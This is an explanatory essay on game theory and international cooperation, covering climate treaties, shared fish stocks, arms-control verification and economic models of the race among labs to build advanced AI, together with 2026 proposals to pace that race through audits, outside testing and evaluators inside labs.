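Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and an EU permit costs €80. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €160. If the exporting country already charges €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes the EU nothing, so the exporting country can collect the €160 itself. The same incentive leads tax havens to adopt the global minimum tax, but it is weaker here because the charge falls only on what a country sells to Europe. A steelmaker can send its cleanest steel there and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge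 makes it easier for the EU to keep its own carbon price, because it protects European producers from being undercut, but it is only a small penalty for countries with no climate policy.

### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It has eliminated 98% of these substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Osmani and Tol acknowledge that the simple model can't explain such high membership. The two main climate treaties differ from the protocol in several ways.

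| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to cut** | All members, with later deadlines for poorer ones | 38 mostly rich countries | Each country sets its own target |
| **Needed to take effect** | 11 countries with two-thirds of consumption | 55 countries, with 55% of rich countries' carbon dioxide | 55 countries with 55% of world emissions |
| **Trade with outsiders** | Banned for the restricted chemicals | No limits | No limits |
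| **Help for poorer countries** | A fund pays their extra costs | Credits for projects there | A collective promise of finance |
| **Penalty for a missed target** | Possible loss of treaty rights, including trade | A larger cut in the next period | None |

Montreal's trade ban made joining more attractive as membership grew, because a country that stayed out could neither buy the chemicals from members nor sell to them. This made the decision something like a stag hunt, in which each country does better by joining if enough others join. Under the minimum-participation rule, the first countries to join knew they would not be acting alone.

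It is hard to know how much the ban contributed, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. The problem was also unusually easy to solve. A handful of chemical companies made most of the CFCs and had begun to find substitutes. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers at home was worth far more than the switch would cost, so the United States had good reason to cut its CFC use even if no other country did. Replacing fossil fuels is a much larger task, and a country that cuts its own emissions gets only a small part of the benefit.

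Members of the Montreal Protocol have also been able to detect cheating by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials cracked down on illegal production, and within about two years emissions had dropped back.

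Kyoto's penalty was easy to avoid. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%, but it could escape this by refusing to take on a target for that period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, withdrew in 2011 without penalty. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and without the United States the treaty couldn't reach the 55% threshold unless Russia joined. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. A minimum-participation rule can thus give a reluctant country considerable bargaining power.

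Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement because each could decide how much to do. In the ten-country model, a country free to choose its own target picks one unit, the same as it would without a treaty. Supporters hope that publishing the targets and reviewing progress will shame governments into doing more. In *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), Nordhaus blames free riding on the voluntary design of both the Kyoto and Paris agreements. This seems fair to Paris, but Kyoto's targets were legally binding, and it lacked a way to make countries accept them or meet them.

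### Fear of a threshold

Countries might not need penalties if they all feared the same disaster. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this with groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing it, with a probability they knew from the start.

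A student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. One who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 if the risk of loss was 90%, €20 if it was 50%, and €36 if it was 10%. Five of the ten groups reached the target at a risk of 90%, one of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. The failures at 10% were sensible, since reaching the target would have cost more than the expected loss. The five failures at 90% are more worrying, because meeting the target would have left everyone in those groups much better off.

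In those sessions the players knew how much they had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what players knew. Most groups that knew the required amount raised it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When players didn't know the required amount, cooperation collapsed, even though they could make pledges to one another before they paid.

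Uncertainty about how much countries must cut to avoid a disaster can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten countries will each lose 15 unless their cuts total at least 50 units, and each unit costs 1 to cut. If each agrees to cut five units, a country that drops its share saves 5 but loses 15, so it has no reason to cheat if the others do their part. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100 units with equal probability. Cutting one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth only 0.15 to the country that pays 1 for it, so no country will cut anything. But that unit is worth 1.5 to the ten together, so they would do best to cut all 100.

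In this example, cooperation survives if the uncertain range is narrower than 15 units, because each unit within the range is then worth more than 1 to the country that cuts it. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line of this sort and tested it in the laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. As predicted, groups behaved very differently on either side of the line.

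Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a clear threshold can replace enforcement if the benefit of avoiding it is high enough. Climate scientists can't give governments a clear threshold. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the Greenland ice sheet would begin an irreversible collapse between 0.8°C and 3°C of warming. This suggests that further research would help countries cooperate only if it narrowed such a range a great deal.

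### What evaluations of treaties find

Most treaties have no clear threshold and no trade penalties, and most don't seem to achieve much. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled results from the 82 better ones. They found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance, which consistently worked. Researchers have evaluated only a small fraction of the roughly 250,000 treaties that exist, though *Lessons for COP30* wrongly describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements.

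Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that showed potential to make treaties on other subjects, such as the environment and human rights, more effective. This agrees with the theory, though trade treaties also have an advantage unrelated to their design. A country that breaks a trade agreement can lose access to its partners' markets, and the partners can punish it without harming anyone else. Members of a climate treaty can't exclude a single country from the benefits of a stable climate.

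These evaluations could overstate or understate the effect of treaties. Governments prefer to sign treaties they already meant to follow, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. A treaty may also change how outsiders behave, and comparing members with outsiders would then miss part of its effect. When chemical companies stopped making CFCs, for instance, countries that had not yet joined the Montreal Protocol found the chemicals harder to buy. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties that had an effect worked more through social pressure and changing norms than through slow legal processes, which gives some support to the hopes behind the Paris Agreement.

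### Who gets the mackerel?

Fish that cross borders give states the same problem on a smaller scale. Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic swim through the waters of the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Russian boats catch them in international waters. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) recommends a total catch each year. The governments have never all agreed on how to divide it, so they set their own quotas. ICES (2025) calculates that catches have exceeded its advice by an average of 39% since 2010.

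For 2026 it recommended no more than 174,357 tonnes. In December 2025, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tonnes, 72% more, and allocated themselves 79.45% of it. According to the text in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, their deal applies through 2028, after which any of them can leave with a year's notice. They had not consulted the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it*.

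In a letter to a fishing industry council, the European Commission (2026) complained that the four-party deal didn't end overfishing and gave Norway and Britain much larger shares than they had in 2020. The EU had called the deal's catch limit too high, but it then based its own quota on that limit to avoid "placing EU fishers at a disadvantage", since a lower quota would have left more fish for its rivals.

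| | 2026 quota, as a share of the 299,010-tonne limit |
|---|---|
| **Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands** | 79% |
| **EU and Greenland** | about 29% |
| **Russia** | about 23% |
| **Total** | about 131% |

The total comes to about 390,000 tonnes, which is more than twice what ICES had recommended but still a real cut. Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, expects a catch of around 400,000 tonnes this year, about half of last year's (*Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026). It estimates the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the threshold below which mackerel breed poorly. ICES has doubled its recommendation for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes, but even if countries follow the advice, there is a 33% risk that the stock will fall below that threshold in 2028.

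Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the improvement vindicated the 2026 catch limit (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). The Norwegian institute attributes the improvement partly to the smaller catch and partly to a good number of two-year-old fish joining the stock, which the 2026 limit can't have caused. A catch closer to the scientific advice would have left more fish in the water.

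Talks on mackerel in March made no progress, according to the European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026). The parties scheduled another round for 17 and 18 September, and on 1 October Gatt was still urging all the coastal states to agree on shares.

They have found it easier to act against an outsider. Since 28 August, rules have capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, compared with the 67,548-tonne quota it set itself. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that other members of the regional fisheries commission may not refuel boats carrying more than this or take fish from them at sea. The EU, Britain and Iceland can also turn such boats away from their ports, as the EU had done over the summer.

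Trade penalties have worked between neighbours in these waters before. In 2013 the EU banned imports of herring and mackerel from the Faroe Islands, which had roughly tripled their own herring quota. It lifted the ban a year later, after the Faroes agreed to catch less herring. But the Faroes are small and sell much of their fish to Europe, and the same measure against Norway or Britain would cost the EU far more.

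### Cod, tuna and the high seas

Norway and Russia still share the cod of the Barents Sea despite bad relations. In October they agreed on quotas for 2027 amid disputes over access to ports and fishing grounds, as Nilsen (2026) reports in *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*. They have managed the stock together since the 1970s and divide most of the cod equally. With only two main parties, each bears a large part of the damage from its own overfishing and knows whom to blame if the stock falls.

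Atlantic yellowfin tuna is the opposite case. *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that the catch has exceeded the total limit for 12 years, and that the more than 50 members of the commission that manages the fish failed again in November to agree on how to share the catch. Because the total limit has not been divided among them, no member has a limit of its own to exceed.

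Two recent treaties cover much more of the ocean. In June 2022 the members of the WTO agreed to ban subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no organization regulates. The agreement took effect in September 2025, after two-thirds of the members had accepted it. Governments can enforce it through the WTO's system for settling disputes, which can allow a country to retaliate with trade restrictions. The members left out the hardest part, general limits on subsidies for building up fleets, and gave themselves four years after the agreement took effect to agree on such limits. If they don't, the agreement ends unless they decide to keep it.

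The High Seas Treaty of 2023 lets its members create protected areas in waters that belong to no country. The sixtieth ratification came in September 2025, enough to bring the treaty into force the following January. Members can create a protected area by a three-quarters vote if they can't reach consensus, so one reluctant country can't block it. But the rules bind only members' ships, a member that objects can opt out on certain grounds, and existing fisheries organizations keep their powers. The treaty also has no trade penalty like the Montreal Protocol's. According to the theory, a fishing nation that expects to lose from the protected areas therefore has little reason to join.

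### What verification achieves

Arms treaties have no outside enforcer either, and an undetected violation can be far more dangerous than a breach of a fishing agreement. In the stag hunt between two countries, one that risked conquest had to be more than 90% confident in the other, because it would lose nine times as much if its trust was misplaced as it would gain if its trust was justified. Inspections can raise that confidence. They also reduce the possible loss, because a country that discovers cheating early has time to respond. If early warning cuts the loss to twice the gain, 67% confidence is enough.

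The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller fleets for France and Italy. It had no inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats could watch, so nobody could gain a large lead in secret. The five powers scrapped many ships and stopped building new battleships for years. They competed instead in cruisers, whose number the treaty didn't limit. Cheating on the size of individual ships was harder to detect. The British learned that an Italian cruiser was well over the permitted weight only when it came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. By then Japan had given notice that it would leave the treaty because it no longer accepted the ratio.

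Nuclear warheads are much easier to hide than battleships. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to inspect the other up to 18 times a year. They also exchanged data and told each other when they moved missiles. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The American government later reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024, but that the United States could no longer be sure. The treaty had no provision for a further extension, and it lapsed in February 2026.

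## Is the race to build advanced AI a multipolar trap?

Companies that build advanced AI are competing for the lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work at least as well as people can. This race is a contest, like the one between grant applicants. It also creates an externality, because a system that nobody can control, or that falls into the wrong hands, could do catastrophic harm to everyone, including the companies that were careful. A company that hurries gains the whole head start but bears only part of the added risk. Nobody has seen how such a race ends, so most of the evidence comes from theoretical models, and their results conflict.

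### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first model of the race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

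Suppose there are n teams, none knows how capable anyone is, and capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by m, and taking the win from a rival is worth se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when se/m = 1/n, so each team chooses

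s = m/(en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when m is 2 and e is 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only their own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% |

More rivals raise the danger because each team is less likely to win, and a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins. Knowledge of capabilities also adds to the danger, since a team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, so a lead of 0.3 over the second team leaves a 70% risk of disaster.

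Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, since the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the risk for five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%.

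The teams in this model choose how safe to be only once and cannot react to one another afterwards, so the model leaves out any restraint that depends on watching a rival and responding to what it does.

### Racing for something worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in the older model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. The new result is that when the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing.

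Suppose AGI would earn the winner 100, a catastrophe would cost every firm 150, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Getting there first is then worth 50 − 75 = −25. Losing to a rival is worth −75, because the firm faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, trying to be first is rational. Dziuda gives this explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, and it would account for executives who warn about AI while spending billions to build it.

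A multipolar trap would also explain why firms might ask for regulation. A firm that slows down alone gives up the prize, while a rule that slows every firm lowers the danger and leaves each firm's chances of winning about the same. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues therefore think that self-interest alone could lead firms to call for industry-wide rules.

Whether limiting computing power or other resources makes AGI safer depends on the number of firms. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above the critical number of firms the effect on safety reverses. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few developers.

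### The prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the rush to build advanced AI comes from competition and how much from the externality. In the model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it. Going slower reduces the danger because it gives safety research more time.

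| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No contest, each lab still choosing alone** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule, delay of at most a year** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Common rule, no limit on delay** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then made the contest just strong enough for labs to choose that speed. The model therefore doesn't predict how fast labs will race, but it can show what would have to be driving them if they did race that fast, and how much slower they would go under a rule that maximized their joint payoff.

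In the model, finishing a month sooner is worth about 2.75% of a lab's expected payoff, of which 0.25 points come from getting the money earlier and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. A lab that slows down alone gives this up and removes only its own third of the danger. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the same delay by all three labs would lower the total danger (the sum of the monthly risks, not the final probability) by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together and their odds of winning stay the same, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

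The share of the risk explained by the contest depends on whether one first removes the contest or the externality, which is the danger each lab creates but does not bear. Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If each lab instead bore all the danger it created but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33%. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44% of the gap and the externality explains the rest.

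One lab's restraint achieves little. If a single lab adopts the 0.06% share, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because rivals in their model slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab gets, and by speeding up if the prize is small.

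Gan also finds that complete openness would work just as well as a common rule. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would speed up every lab. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish, so this is more an argument about incentives than a practical plan.

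The common rule in the last row would take almost all computing power away from capability research for years, and it is hard to imagine any government enforcing that. The model also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting for better AI. In the model, delay helps only because safety research makes steady progress without more capable systems to study. If safety research made no progress without such systems, a slower pace would only mean more months of exposure to risk, and even labs acting together would not slow down.

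### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

It seems obvious that a large enough disaster would frighten rivals into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Suppose launching AGI costs 10, works safely half the time, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each of two rivals 200. If the AI is worth V, the one that launches it can expect

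0.5V − 100 − 10

and the other can expect −100, because the disaster hits both. When a player compares going first with coming second, the 100 appears on both sides and cancels. Going first is better as soon as V exceeds 20. But launching is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds 220. Between these values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where rivals launch although they expect to lose by it. If the disaster costs 400 instead of 200, the lower limit stays at 20 and the upper one rises to 420, so the region grows.

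The race gets worse when a company believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, going first lowers the expected loss by 20, because the chance of disaster falls by 10 percentage points. That is more than the cost of launching, so the company would go ahead even if the AI had no commercial value. In this case, the prospect of a worse disaster does change behaviour, because it makes the company that fears disaster most launch sooner.

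Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, can change speed at any time, and see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

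Suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves to match safety, each makes an extra half-year of progress every year. Each firm then gains 10% from its own extra progress and loses 5% from its rival's, for a net gain of 5%. If the yearly risk of disaster from getting ahead of safety is below 5%, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, so pacing cannot last. A firm whose rival always races gives up 10% a year by pacing, which is worthwhile if the risk is above 10%, so permanent racing is then no longer an equilibrium. Between 5% and 10%, the firms are in a stag hunt, where either pacing or racing can last.

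The two models differ over what happens when one side waits. In Tan's, the rival launches an equally dangerous system at the same moment, so waiting prevents nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader sets the level of danger, so its pause keeps both firms safe at least until the other catches up. Tan's model fits a rival that is equally close to launching and certain to do it, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits a company with some lead, or rivals who expect their restraint to be returned. Tan accepts that the pressure to launch would disappear if there were reliable evidence that the rival was years away, but warns that a trailing rival may rush out an unsafe system if it sees the leader about to finish.

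The hopeful result fails if firms have already gone far beyond what is safe, because they would have to give up too much profit while waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing. Pacing, like Gan's common rule, also works only if safety improves while the firms hold back.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because AI companies use models internally before they release them, and a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 12% a year, the formula in the paper implies that pacing holds at a risk of 5.5% a year if rivals see each other's progress within about 17 months. At a risk of 5.1%, they must see it within three and a half months. Outside evaluators who track internal work could shorten the delay. Knowledge of rivals helps here, contrary to the older finding that it is dangerous, because these firms can respond to what they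 learn.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who want their country to race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) summarize the argument for racing in *Against racing to AGI* before disputing it. Supporters say that AGI may arrive soon, and that whoever controls it first may be able to dominate everyone else. They think much depends on whether that is a democracy or a dictatorship, and that other countries are already racing or will. They add that good AI would cure diseases and create wealth, so delaying it would delay those benefits. They also argue that researchers learn to make powerful AI safe by studying it, and increasingly by using it, so slowing down would slow safety research too. In their view, even a short lead could become decisive if AI speeds up its own development.

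The argument about safety research is the strongest of these, because it contradicts an assumption behind both Gan's common rule and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing. But it doesn't require racing at full speed, since a company can stop at a given level of capability and study the system it has.

The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that AI differs from an arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints for fear that somebody else will. Grace added in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, that the fact that people are racing doesn't prove that racing is in their interest. They may be making a mistake, like cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates. Katzke and Futerman (2025) likewise call the competition between states a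 trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when one game turns into the other. Suppose two countries each get 0 if neither builds advanced AI. If one builds it safely, that country gains 1 and the other loses 1. If the AI goes wrong, both lose 9. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

| Outcome for us | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
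|---|---|---|
| **Only we race** | 0.5 | −1 |
| **Neither races** | 0 | 0 |
| **Both race** | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| **Only they race** | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk of disaster is 5% and a stag hunt if it is 20%. It changes at 10%, where racing alone is worth 0, the same as if neither side races. In general, the threshold is W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from disaster. If D is 99 times W, the threshold is 1%.

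Above that threshold, restraint is possible but not easy. By the rule for stag hunts given earlier, a country facing a 20% risk should hold back if it is more than 44% confident that the other will. At an 11% risk it needs to be about 90% confident, because racing alone is then only slightly worse than peace, while being left behind is much worse than racing too. The post also assumes that a country racing alone runs the same risk as two racing each other. A lone racer could take more care, which would make racing alone more tempting and raise the threshold.

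*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, reaches a similar conclusion despite its title. Cooperation becomes more stable once countries think the downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of getting it first, although they may still race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that pausing is a state's best response when the risk is high enough, but how high depends on how far apart the two sides are.

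The dispute is therefore partly about numbers that nobody knows. Two leaders with the same information can face different games because one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 20%. The dispute is also about whose payoffs count. Grace points out that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the researchers and investors involved may care a great deal. An executive who could gain fame and a fortune may face a prisoner's dilemma even when the country faces a stag hunt.

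Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any opponent is certain to race, and argue that when a country races, it makes others more likely to do the same. If they are right, the belief that a race is unavoidable helps cause one. They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race.

### The calls and proposals of 2026

In 2026, people inside the industry began asking for a slower pace, in terms similar to those of these models. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. In September, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for slowing down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

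This is what one would expect from people in a multipolar trap, but it is weak evidence of one, because people who wanted rules to protect their companies from new competitors would say the same. The letter's factual claims are also in dispute. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written after its authors had assessed the letter, finds good evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. The paper reports less certainty about how much this will speed up AI or how severe the risks are, but still recommends some preparation.

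On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI or require companies to publish the audits.

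In Gan's model, such an accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up. Audits could lead labs to do more safety research. If all three labs raised it from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop would be larger if the labs didn't respond to the lower danger by racing harder.

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping regulation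 to benefit itself.

A rule can free competitors from a multipolar trap only if it makes hurrying less rewarding, lets others see who is hurrying, and covers everyone who could take the lead.

| | Changes the payoffs? | Verifies conduct? | Binds every competitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July letter** | No | Asks for tools that could | No, though it seeks an international effort |
| **September call** | No | No | No |
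| **White House Accord** | Very little | Partly, through audits that may stay private | No, six companies take part voluntarily |
| **November proposals** | Yes, if the government can block training | Yes, through testing and evaluators inside labs | Only labs that American law can reach |

The first two may still help if the race is a stag hunt, since talk helped in the commons experiments even without enforcement. But the players in those experiments could see the group's total, whereas AI companies can't yet see how fast their rivals are moving internally, so a promise to slow down is hard to check.

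Sacks's charge may be true and still not be a good reason to reject the proposals. Common rules can serve the companies that ask for them by making the race less dangerous, by keeping out new rivals, or both. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, having fewer competitors lowers the risk, so any rule that works might also give existing companies some protection. A better test is whether the rule slows the companies that asked for it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow them, but paperwork that only large companies can afford would mostly burden smaller ones. Companies that agree among themselves to limit their pace may break competition law, which is one reason to prefer a limit set by government.

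None of the proposals binds Chinese developers, and the US government has refused to work with China on AI safety. An American law could still end the race among American companies. A country with a lead can slow down for a while without losing it, but not indefinitely unless its rival slows down too. Checking that both had slowed down would mean monitoring data centres and training runs in both countries, and two governments that won't discuss safety have little chance of agreeing on inspectors.

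The proposals also leave the prize for winning unchanged. In Tan's example, launching too early in order to be first would stop being attractive if the loser could count on about 48% of the winner's gains. Another option is a large deposit that a company forfeits if it launches an unsafe system. To delay the launch until it was worthwhile for the two rivals together, the deposit would have to equal the harm to both, which is 400 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit as large as the cost of a global catastrophe, but even a smaller one would make hurrying less attractive. Sharing the gains requires no deposit, but the loser would have to trust a winner who might by then be too powerful for anyone to hold to the agreement.
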